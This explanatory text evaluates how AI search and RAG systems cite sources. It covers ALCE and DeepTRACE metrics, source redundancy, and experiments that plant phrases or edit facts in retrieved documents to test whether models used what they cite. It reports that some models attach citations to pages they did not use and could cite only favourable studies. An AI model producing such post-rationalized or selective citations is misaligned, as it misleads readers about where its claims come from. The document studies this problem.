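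The rule can go wrong when sources support only part of a statement. Suppose statement 3 also cited A. A alone cannot support the cost, and B and D still support it without A, so A counts as irrelevant. By the same reasoning, B counts as irrelevant because A and D are enough. ALCE would reject both, although the statement needs one of them. The human raters in the earlier study avoided this by counting a partly supporting citation as precise if the cited sources together fully support the statement and none does so alone.

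Gao and colleagues could not automate that rule in 2023, because their software only distinguished support from no support. Its judgments matched people's more closely on recall (a kappa of 0.70) than on precision (0.53). It found 76% of the citations that people considered irrelevant, but about a third of the citations it flagged were ones people considered acceptable. An auditor should therefore recheck any citation that such software flags.

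High recall and precision do not guarantee a useful answer. When Gao and colleagues copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result, both measures reached 98.7% on one set of questions. But the copied text contained only 19% of the expected short answers, compared with 40% for ChatGPT's answers.

Combining recall and precision into an F1 score can also hide a difference that matters to an auditor. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used ALCE to compare two ways of citing the same answers. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, reached 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision when it cited its own answers. A much smaller model trained for citation reached 54.8% recall and 65.9% precision. Their F1 scores were almost identical (59.7 and 59.8), but the smaller model left more statements without full support and attached fewer useless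 citations.

### DeepTRACE's eight measures

Users notice repetition too. For *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 21 people tried three AI search engines. Twelve found separately numbered sources with the same or very similar content. One participant complained that the engine was "just giving me one website but citing it differently multiple times". Thirteen objected to engines listing sources that the answer never cited. Nineteen wanted more sources, so participants probably objected to duplicates and padding rather than to long lists.

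The same research group turned these complaints into an automated audit. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, released in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) defines eight measures. Scripts collect answers and sources from public websites, and a model judge splits each answer into statements and compares every statement with every listed source. This produces the same two tables as above. The researchers left out about 15% of links because the software could not read the pages.

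The table defines the measures and applies them to the answer about the bicycle. DeepTRACE's support table contains only yes or no, so partial support counts as no here.

| Measure | Definition | Bicycle answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question lacks statements for or against the view that the question implies | Does not apply |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer also has the highest of five confidence ratings for its tone | Does not apply |
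| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question, divided by all statements | 6/6 = 100% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites, divided by all listed sources | 1/5 = 20% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports, divided by all relevant statements | 2/6 = 33% |
| Source necessity | The smallest number of sources that can support every supported statement, divided by all listed sources | 2/5 = 40% |
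| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement, divided by all citations | 5/10 = 50% |
| Citation thoroughness | Citations whose source supports the statement, divided by all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it | 5/11 = 45% |

The paper's printed formula for uncited sources divides the number of *cited* sources by the number listed, but its worked example and results use the definition in the table.

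Source necessity depends only on the support table. Statements 1, 2, 4 and 5 each have at least one source that fully supports them. Statement 4 needs C. Statements 2 and 5 need A, B or E, any of which also supports statement 1. The answer therefore needs only two sources, C and any one of A, B or E. The measure gives the number of sources an answer needs but doesn't determine which ones to keep.

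Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this calculation a "minimum vertex cover", which is a different problem. Suppose a line joins each statement to every source that supports it. A vertex cover is a set of statements and sources that includes at least one end of every line. The smallest such set has four members here, which would give a source necessity of 80% instead of 40%. The researchers evidently mean the smallest set of sources that covers the statements, because the necessary sources in their own example leave out one that supports two statements. An auditor using their software should check which number it calculates.

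### What DeepTRACE found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked each system 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions from the website ProCon and 135 were research questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results are from August 2025, and newer versions have since replaced these systems. The Sources column shows the average number per answer, and the other columns show percentages.

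| System | Sources | Uncited sources | Unsupported statements | Source necessity | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 3.5 | 1.1 | 30.8 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 24.4 |
| Bing Copilot search | 4.0 | 36.2 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 65.8 | 20.5 |
| Perplexity search | 3.4 | 8.4 | 31.6 | 68.9 | 49.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.5 search | 3.4 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 39.8 | 23.8 |
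| GPT-5 search | 13.5 | 51.7 | 58.9 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 66.3 | 74.6 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| You.com ARI | 198.6 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 96.8 |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5 | 97.5 | 5.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6 | 90.2 | 31.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 14.5 | 53.6 | 33.1 | 50.3 | 27.1 |

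On debate questions, the first four systems gave one-sided answers 49% to 90% of the time. The others ranged from 0% for ARI to 95% for Copilot Think Deeper. The first four gave overconfident answers 19% to 82% of the time, and the rest did so less than 20% of the time (the table has no figure for ARI). Between 76% and 85% of the first four systems' statements were relevant, compared with 87.5% for GPT-5 deep research and 12% to 46% for the other six.

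Bing Copilot listed the most sources of the first four systems, but its longer list was no better as evidence. On average, only about two of its four sources were necessary, and more than a third went uncited.

Source necessity can be low because sources repeat one another or because they support nothing. Perplexity's deep research mode scored 5.5%, but 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source, so its sources were probably useless for those statements rather than redundant. An auditor should report source necessity next to the share of unsupported statements.

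Some of the deep research figures can hardly be right. ARI's answers averaged 39 statements with 1.7 citations each, or about 66 citations, yet they supposedly cited all 199 sources. Gemini's averaged about five citations but supposedly cited 28 sources. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in its text but 50.3% in its table.

The best result looks doubtful too. GPT-5 deep research scores 87.5% on relevance, source necessity and thoroughness, and 12.5% of its statements are unsupported, so the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. They also do for ARI and GPT-5 search, although the definitions don't require this. The first four rows have no such obvious problems and are safer to quote.

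The judge is another weak point. Two people checked 100 of its support decisions, and the correlation between their labels and the judge's was 0.62. For yes-or-no labels, kappa can't exceed this correlation, so agreement was lower than for most of the support judges in the previous section. *Search Engines in an AI Era* reports the same correlations, 0.62 for support and 0.72 for confidence ratings, with GPT-4o as the judge. DeepTRACE uses GPT-5 by default, so its agreement figures may well be for GPT-4o instead.

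### Statements that need two sources

Like Onweller and colleagues' fact check, DeepTRACE judges each source alone, so it would mark both citations for statement 3 inaccurate. As a result, the bicycle answer's citation accuracy is 50%, while its ALCE precision is 70%. This mistake also raises the share of unsupported statements from 17% to 33% and makes D look unnecessary, which lowers source necessity from 60% to 40%.

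Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, ran into this problem when they tested their deep research agent on a benchmark that scores each citation separately. The agent collects facts from many pages in a graph and uses gaps in the graph to plan further searches. With GPT-5, its citation accuracy was 58% with the graph and 61% without it. They then sampled 20 cases and judged all the citations for each claim together. Accuracy was then 90.5% with the graph and 90.4% without it.

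These numbers probably overstate the undercounting. The sample was small, and the researchers had an interest in explaining their agent's lower score. Judging citations together also hides irrelevant ones, because one good source is enough for the whole group to pass. In the bicycle answer, D's citation for the charging time would pass along with A's.

An auditor can avoid both errors by first checking whether the cited sources together support the statement. If they do, the auditor removes each one in turn. A source is necessary if the remaining sources no longer support the statement without it. If they still do, the removed source is redundant when it supports at least part of the statement and irrelevant when it supports none of it. If statement 3 cited A, B and D, this procedure would label D necessary and A and B redundant, which is more accurate than ALCE's verdict. The auditor could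 then delete A or B but not both, as with the three pages on Mont Blanc's height.

### Corroboration and repetition

A redundant source can be more than decorative, even though the statement keeps its support without it. In statement 1, B can reasonably be called decorative because it only repeats the press release in A. C also supports the statement, but someone at the magazine rode the bicycle and measured the distance. Without C, the reader would have only the manufacturer's word for the range.

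Independent confirmation makes a shared mistake less likely. Suppose the manufacturer's figure is wrong one time in ten, and the magazine's is too, for unrelated reasons. Both would be wrong only one time in a hundred, so if they agree, the chance that the figure is wrong is about 1%. Five pages that copy the press release leave that chance at 10%. Real sources are seldom so independent. If the magazine used the manufacturer's test procedure, for example, its agreement is weaker evidence.

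Source necessity does not reflect this difference. C counts as necessary in the bicycle answer only because it also supports the statement about cold weather. Without that statement, A alone would support every statement that any single source fully supports, and C, the only independent test, would count as unnecessary. DeepTRACE classes a source necessity below 60% as "problematic". An answer that makes one medical claim and cites two independent trials would score 50%, although many readers would want both.

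Citation thoroughness has the opposite fault. Six pairs in the support table have full support but no citation, and five of them involve the manufacturer's figures in A, B or E. Citing these five would raise thoroughness from 45% to 91% without giving the reader new evidence. Counts of supported citations have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that posts on Baijiahao, a Chinese publishing platform, often reproduce material from better sites, and that citing them can inflate a system's score.

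To tell confirmation from copying, an auditor has to find out where each source got its information, starting with the second-hand marks from the support check. Phrases such as "according to the company", links to a press release and identical wording reveal many copies. A small difference, such as the magazine's 118 km, can suggest a separate measurement, while another page with exactly 120 km may have taken the number from the manufacturer. A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying, because two people who measure separately are unlikely to make the same odd error.

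Different web addresses are weak evidence that two sources are independent. Shi and colleagues' agent skips addresses it has already visited, but that would not catch the same article on two websites. A model could compare the pages and suggest which ones share an origin, and a person could then check the pages behind the most important statements. Some cases will remain unclear, since a journalist may have confirmed a company's figure without saying so. The auditor should mark these "origin unknown" and not count them as independent.

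The auditor can then record each source's origin and count origins instead of pages. A, B and E all come from the manufacturer, while C and D each have their own origin. The bicycle answer therefore has three origins, and it needs all of them once the auditor accepts joint support for the cost. Source necessity was only 40% because two sources were copies and one statement needed two sources.

A source is decorative for the evidence if removing it leaves every statement with full support from as many independent origins as before. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on real answers. Under the rule, the auditor could remove E from the bicycle answer, and then B as long as statements 2 and 3 cite A instead. A is the better page to keep because the figures come from it, though a copy is a useful backup if the original disappears.

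The rule also keeps C for statement 1, the main thing the user asked about. A second origin for a background statement is seldom worth the reader's time, so the auditor can count origins only for statements labelled evidence.

A, B and E are interchangeable as evidence, but the model may have taken its figures from any one of them or from none. To find out, the auditor would have to remove pages from the model's input and see whether the answer changes.

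## Testing whether the model used the source

Before removing any pages, the auditor has to decide what would show that the model used one. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) propose calling a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document for this answer and the document both supports the claim and causally affected it. Their definition appears in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper with the Berlin example.

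A citation is faithful only if the source supports the claim and the model used the source to produce it. A post-rationalized citation may support the claim even though the model didn't use it. Recording it only as "unfaithful" loses that information, so the audit needs separate columns for support and use.

Systems that add links after the model has finished writing fail the definition by design, unless the search happens to return pages the model had already read. For other systems, Wallat and colleagues consider a single complete test of causal influence an open problem. They describe two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. The first is that if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should write something different or reach the same statement in another way. The second, which is the only one they tested, is that if someone adds irrelevant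 documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong source

The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. The model answered 1,444 real user questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, usually about four words or word fragments long, and added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase. They ran the model again to see whether it would now cite the altered document.

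For example, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered Carl Weathers and cited two documents. The researchers then added the actor's name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. In its new answer, the model cited the Nixon passage as well as the same two documents.

In 116 of 936 cases (12%), the model cited an unrelated document that contained a planted phrase. The rate was much higher for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited (273 of 476, or 57%) and for documents it had cited for a different statement (290 of 525, or 55%).

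The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't show that 57% of Command R+'s ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The 476 cases are planted phrases rather than citations in ordinary answers, and they exclude 226 cases in which the original statement did not reappear in the second answer.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the doctored documents contained enough information to answer the question. The model produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases when given only a doctored document, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when given the documents it had originally cited. The doctored documents were clearly worse sources, but the rate for the original documents is surprisingly low. Answers can change a lot whenever the input changes, which complicates any test that compares two runs.

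### The same test with a control

The model might have cited some of the doctored passages even without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, a repeat of the experiment from September 2026, therefore compare each result with a run in which they planted nothing:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the phrase − share citing it without the phrase

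Their base model was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, and the planted phrase was always four consecutive words from the model's own answer. The strict count included a case only if the sentence closest to the original statement cited the doctored passage, while the loose count included any case where the answer cited that passage anywhere.

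The table gives the attributable rates for the base model in percentage points. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses text from the web.

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage, strict | Passage from another question, strict | Passage cited for another sentence, strict | Passage cited for another sentence, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 | −15.9 |
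| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 | −10.4 |

Khan and Bhuyan treat the first column as their main result. Its control rate must be zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input, for which the model had not cited that passage for that statement. On two of the three Wikipedia datasets, about one citation in seven therefore moved to a passage because of four added words.

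The control overturns the loose-count result for the variant in the last column. The researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, so the loose count is 100% without planting. With planting it was 79% to 90%, which means only that the model dropped some citations when its input changed. The strict count does show an effect for this variant, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The control also doesn't invalidate the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found with this kind of planting, since they describe counting only citations for the original statement.

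The two studies' main figures, 57% and 3% to 15%, are still far apart. The models differ, and Khan and Bhuyan kept the cases in which the statement had changed. The citation rules probably matter as well. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average and could add another, as it did with Nixon. Qwen could cite only one, so it had to drop its original citation to add a new one.

### What following a planted phrase proves

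In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

This is good evidence that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but much weaker evidence about where the model got Ledger's name. The model may have taken the name from the article both times and chosen the citation in a separate step, or the name may have come from its training data. The original citation could have been faithful even though a planted phrase later moved it.

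Ignoring the planted phrase doesn't show that a model's citations are faithful either. The model could answer from training and then carefully choose a passage that supports the answer, which would still be post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of the cases in which the citation moved. The prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the planted words. The summary also mentions the Joker, so a model could have read the planted words as a garbled statement that Ledger plays him. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many cases fit this reading.

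### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Those researchers used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a known answer. An agent that learned to find answers in documents might also have learned to cite the right documents.

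None of the twelve comparisons (three agents on four datasets) showed a significant improvement over the base model. The only significant difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, following the planted phrase in 5.9% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the base model. The agents probably didn't improve because their reward did not depend on citations, so attaching the wrong passage to a right answer did not lower it.

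The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a small improvement. It also gave all the agents the same five passages and did not let them search, so training could still have improved citations when agents choose their own searches, as they did during training.

### Changing the fact in the source

A more direct test of use is to change the relevant information in a document, a condition Wallat and colleagues did not test. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this test on six small open models. For example, if the retrieved passages said a bridge opened in 1932 and the model repeated that year, the researchers would change it to 1908 in every passage and ask again. A model that then answered 1908 relied on the passages, while one that still answered 1932 relied on its training. They discarded most answers that gave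 both years or neither.

The share of answers that came from training rather than the passages ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as they did to answers from the passages. A reader therefore couldn't tell the two kinds of answer apart by checking for a citation.

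These rates depend on how strange the false year looks. When Abbas and colleagues moved the date by two to five years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from its training in 4.6% of cases. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%. An earlier version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, and these leftover clues roughly doubled the measured rates.

Larger models may also detect the tampering. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false value from the passages and the original value, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger and would probably detect tampering more often, so an auditor would need subtler changes to test them.

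Abbas and colleagues also found that an entailment model, which checks whether a source supports a claim, was no better than guessing at identifying answers that came from training. They explain that an AI answering from training cites a page that agrees with what it has written. That is true of ordinary answers, because the page and the AI's training usually agree. It doesn't explain this result, because the edited pages gave a different date from the one in the answer. The entailment model missed a contradiction that a person comparing the two dates would have caught.

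Changing a page and removing it can give opposite results. Suppose a model can answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany without a source, but normally follows the documents it is given. If the auditor changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" on the page, the model answers Bonn. If the auditor removes the page, the model still answers Berlin. The first test shows that the page can change the answer, and the second shows that the model can give the original answer without it. An auditor who reports that a model "used" a source should say which test supports that claim.

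### Removing sources one at a time

In a leave-one-out test, the auditor removes one source, runs the model again and compares the answers. If the software provides probabilities, the auditor can instead measure how much less likely the original statement becomes without the source. This also detects effects too small to change the wording.

The test fails when sources repeat one another. Suppose the model states that the electric bicycle's battery holds 0.6 kWh, and had read only the manufacturer's press release (A) and the news article that repeats it (B). The table gives invented probabilities that a model writes "0.6 kWh".

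| Pages in the input | Model that depends on the pages | Model that knows the figure from training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98% | 98% |
| Only A | 97% | 97% |
| Only B | 97% | 97% |
| Neither | 5% | 96% |

Removing either A or B alone lowers the probability by one percentage point in both columns. An auditor using a leave-one-out test would conclude that neither page mattered to either model. This is correct for the second model but badly wrong for the first, which can get the figure only from these pages. The difference appears only when the auditor removes both pages.

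The support table from the redundancy check shows which pages to remove together. If a statement still appears in the answer after every page that supports it is removed, the model didn't need those pages. If it disappears, the model needed at least one of them, but the test can't identify which. When two pages contain the same figure, there may be no right answer as to which one the model took it from, so it is reasonable to record use for the whole group.

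The auditor could try to find out which copy the model used by changing the figure in B to 0.7 kWh. But that would show which page the model uses when the two disagree, which might not be the one it used when they agreed.

### Removing random sets of sources

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes several randomly chosen sources at once. It distinguishes contributive sources, which cause a model to write a statement, from corroborative sources, which support the statement. This matches the distinction between use and support. The method scores only contribution, so it can also find a passage that the model used but misread.

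A source in ContextCite is usually a single sentence. The program keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability and measures the probability p that the model would write the original statement from what remains. After repeating this with different random sets, it fits an equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is 1 if that sentence is present and 0 if it isn't. Each w is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The logarithm turns a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number without limits, which is easier to predict with a sum. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small scores towards zero because usually only a few sentences matter to a statement.

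In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences, while a leave-one-out test would have needed 98 removals. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects.

Random removal also helps in the bicycle example. If the program tries all four combinations in the table equally often and applies no LASSO penalty, A and B each score about 3.4 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. The method can separate the two models because one combination in four contains neither page. It would do worse with many copies. With ten copies, only one random set in 1,024 would omit them all, so 32 removals would probably not include that set.

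On real answers, removing passages is a weak way to find statements that came from training. Abbas and colleagues took pairs of answers, one from training and one from the passages, and checked how often a leave-one-out test ranked them correctly. It ranked 54% to 67% of pairs correctly, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with all the passages and with none did better, at 79% on average. But a model may still take a fact from a passage when it has already learned that fact in training, and they acknowledge that their comparison measures what the model had learned, not what it used.

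Removal tests also need a control for random variation. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same input twice, and in 15% of cases only one of the two answers cited the page being checked. If an auditor removes a page and the citations change once, the change could be due to chance. It is safer to run the model several times with the page and several times without it.

### Seven influential sources that the answer did not cite

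Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combine a leave-one-out test with the list of citations. They remove each document in turn and compare the new answer with the old one:

influence = 0.8 × change in wording + 0.2 × change in citations

Both changes run from 0 to 1. The change in wording is 1 minus the share of distinct words across the two answers that appear in both. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question or a small minimum, whichever is higher. This gives four verdicts. The numbers in brackets are for the one question the paper discusses in detail.

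| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used (1) | Hallucinated citation (1) |
| Not cited | Uncited influential (7) | Low influence (1) |

The question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received ten documents and correctly answered that both were American. It cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. However, one of them fell below the threshold, and seven uncited documents were above it. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that pages about other American filmmakers may have reinforced the answer.

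This is a single case. Faizan and Alharthi ran their citation check on 7,405 questions but switched off the influence test for that run, because it would have required about eleven model runs per question. The test also compares each document's score with the median, so a document can fail just because the others scored higher.

In this case, the ten documents had an average influence of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Even the lowest score must have been at least 0.65, so all ten would have counted as influential with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Removing almost any document evidently made the model rewrite most of its answer, which also contained a summary of the evidence and an explanation. This shows that the model's wording is sensitive to its input, but not that the seven uncited documents supplied information.

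"Hallucinated citation" is also a poor name for the second verdict, because the document exists and the benchmark lists it as evidence. A low score doesn't prove that the document had no effect. If removing the document lowers the probability of the model's preferred word from 90% to 60%, the model may still write the same word, and a comparison of wording would show no change.

### How one model decides to cite

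All these tests rely on the model's inputs and outputs as evidence of use. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document stated that Kampala is the capital. They then copied the model's internal values at one point from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

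Copying the model's internal values at the name "Uganda" in the question from one run to another could switch the citation on or off, although the question was worded the same in both runs. The model seems to detect early in its processing that a name in the question also appears in the document, and it carries this signal forward to the point where it either cites or stops.

The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the decision. Van Dort and Heuss had expected them to be, if the model cites a document because that is where it got the answer. In a further test, they strengthened the components involved in citing by 20%, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

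These results make it plausible that answering and citing are partly separate processes. This would explain how four planted words can move a citation while the answer stays the same. It would also mean that a model can cite a page because it names the subject of the question, even if the model used nothing from the page.

The evidence comes from one fairly small model, given one short document at a time and asked factual questions with a single answer. The irrelevant documents contained neither the name in the question nor the answer, so a document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have been a better test of name matching. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show how much that process overlaps with citing. On questions that require several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of fully correct citation sets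 only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### Logs of the pages a system read

An outside auditor usually can't remove a page from a commercial chatbot's search results or examine the model's internal values, but some systems provide a log of the pages they found. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such logs with the citations in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. The median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models had ten pages in its log and cited five. For Google's Gemini models, the medians were four pages and no citations.

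A system's log can show only that the model had the opportunity to use a page. Strauss and colleagues assume that the system consumed every page in its log, and they count each uncited page as content used without credit. Some of those pages may have contributed nothing to the answer.

Logs are better for ruling out use than for confirming it. If a complete log doesn't contain a cited page, the model can't have read that page while answering. But few outsiders can tell whether a log is complete. OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to cite nearly every page they read, but 7% of their citations pointed to pages missing from the logs. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs leave out many pages that the answer does not cite. Such filtering would make the log match the citations regardless of what the model had read.

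### Overlap between the page and the answer

When no log is available, the auditor can still compare the answer's text with the cited pages. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, define citation absorption as a cited page's contribution of language, evidence, structure or facts to an answer. They estimate it with a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.20 × citations (full marks for three or more) + 0.15 × earliness of the first citation + 0.20 × share of the answer's paragraphs covered + 0.25 × similarity of vocabulary + 0.20 × overlap of two- and three-word phrases

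Across 18,151 cited pages, the average score was 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.06 for both Google and Perplexity. ChatGPT also cited the fewest pages per answer, about seven, compared with 12 for Google and 16 for Perplexity. ChatGPT may read fewer pages but use them more thoroughly, though the authors note that the score does not show cause and effect.

The formula also calls for caution because its first three parts, worth 0.55 in total, depend on where and how often the answer cites the page. A page cited early and in every paragraph could score high even if the answer shares no distinctive words with it. The other two parts measure shared language, but many pages about the same fact use similar language. A sentence about the capital of Germany, for example, will resemble thousands of pages that the model never opened for this answer.

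Unusual details are better evidence that the model used a source. If the bicycle answer gave the range in frost as 85 km, the magazine's road test would be the obvious origin, because the manufacturer's pages don't contain that number. A fact that first appeared after the model's training ended must have come from something the model read for the answer. Even then, the auditor should check whether another retrieved page contains the same detail.

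### Page layout and citation credit

The number of citations a page receives can change with how it is presented. Selvam and Ghosh recorded GPT-5.4's searches for 129 everyday questions and selected 113 pairs of pages in which both pages appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair both as continuous prose and as structured text with headings and lists. They then replayed each conversation with one version or the other and had the model write the final answer again.

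The structured version received about 0.5 more citations per answer than the prose version, while citations to the other page of the pair hardly changed. The answers stated the facts common to both pages about equally often with either version. The page therefore gained citations mostly without adding those facts to the answer, which is another problem with measuring use by counting citations.

It is less certain that layout alone caused the shift, because the two versions also differed in wording. Selvam and Ghosh tried to isolate layout by putting each sentence of the prose version on its own line in a list. Across all the pairs, this made the answer 6.7 percentage points more likely to cite the page at all. In a smaller set with repeated runs, it made a citation 5 points less likely on average, though that drop could be due to chance. It is safer to attribute the extra citations to the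 combined change in wording and layout.

A page's position in the search results is also a poor sign of use. Answers cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a results list, but 43% of those in fifth place. When Selvam and Ghosh moved the same page above or below the page it was paired with, its citation rate differed by only about 8 percentage points, and in a second set of pairs there was no difference. Most of the original gap probably arose because search engines put better pages first.

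### Does use matter if the reader can check the source?

A reader who opens a cited page and finds the statement there has evidence for it, even if the model didn't use the page to write the answer. Scholars also write things they already know and look up a reference afterwards, and few readers would mind. For a simple fact such as the height of Mont Blanc, it doesn't seem to matter whether the model used the source. In the comparison by Saxena and colleagues, the systems that attached citations after writing had better support.

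Wallat and colleagues reply that many sources, especially in law and medicine, are too complex for readers to check easily. Readers then judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, which makes sense only if the sources shaped the answer. This is a good reason to want faithful citations, but they wouldn't be enough to protect these readers, since a model can use an excellent source and still misread it.

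A better reply is that an answer can leave out pages that contradict it. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement improves sleep, and a search finds eight studies that show no benefit and two that show one. A model that learned in training that the supplement works could say so and cite only the two favourable studies. Both citations would pass the support check, but a reader who opened them would learn nothing of the other eight studies. A model that based its answer on all ten would be more likely to report the disagreement, although it could also cite selectively.

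Whether a model used the source it cites matters even more to someone judging a whole system. Two models could give the same correct answer about a medical guideline, with the same supporting citation, when one followed the source and the other answered from training. If the guideline changes, the first model can give the new advice as soon as it retrieves the new page, but the second may keep giving the old advice until its developer retrains it.

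Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from training should leave out the citation or name its own memory as the source. Leaving it out would deprive readers of a page they could use to check the statement. It would be more useful to label each link as either the page the answer came from or a page found afterwards that agrees with it. Developers whose systems add all their links after writing the answer could apply the second label today without running any of these tests.

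## Whether a citation's function predicts support or use

An auditor can label a citation's function in seconds from the text of the answer. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires opening it, and testing whether the model used the source requires running the model again, often many times. If the labels predicted support or use, an auditor could skip much of this work. Logic can settle whether a label guarantees either one, but finding out whether it makes them more likely takes data.

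### One answer, eight histories

Suppose a user asks whether a town's museum is open on Mondays. A chatbot replies that it is closed and adds that the building was once a flour mill, with one citation for each statement. On the five-label sheet, the first citation is evidence and the second is background. The table gives invented histories for each citation.

| Label | Supports the statement? | Did the model use it? | What happened |
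|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Yes | Yes | The model copied the opening hours from the museum's page. |
| Evidence | Yes | No | The model knew the hours from training and then cited the museum's page, which agrees. |
| Evidence | No | Yes | The page lists Monday closing for the museum's café, and the model misread it. |
| Evidence | No | No | The model knew the hours from training and cited an article on the museum's paintings. |
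| Background | Yes | Yes | The model took the mill from a passing remark in a travel guide. |
| Background | Yes | No | The model knew about the mill from training and then cited a local history that confirms it. |
| Background | No | Yes | The page describes a mill next door, and the model confused the two buildings. |
| Background | No | No | The model knew about the mill from training and cited a list of nearby hotels. |

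The user sees the same two sentences whichever of these things happened, so a labeller who reads only the answer must give them the same labels in each case. A function label therefore can't guarantee that the source supports the claim or that the AI used the source.

This argument also applies to schemes that put use into the definition. For Jurgens and colleagues, a "uses" citation is one where the citing authors use data or methods from the cited work. If that label is correct, the authors did use the work, but a labeller can't be sure it is correct without knowing how they produced the paper. From the text alone, a labeller can tell only that the authors claim to have used the work.

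Human authors also cite sources as evidence for claims that the sources don't support. *Beware ‘persuasive communication devices’ when writing and reading scientific articles* lists citing work that is neutral on the author's point as one way of misleading readers. *Telephone Games* describes a case in psychology in which many researchers justified using a measure called the inverse efficiency score by citing articles that do not back its use. Most of these researchers seem to have relied on what earlier users of the measure wrote about those articles. A labeller would reasonably have classed these citations as "method", one of the categories that look most important.

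### Asking authors what influenced them

Function labels could still be a useful clue to how much a source mattered. Researchers can test this for human authors by asking them about each source.

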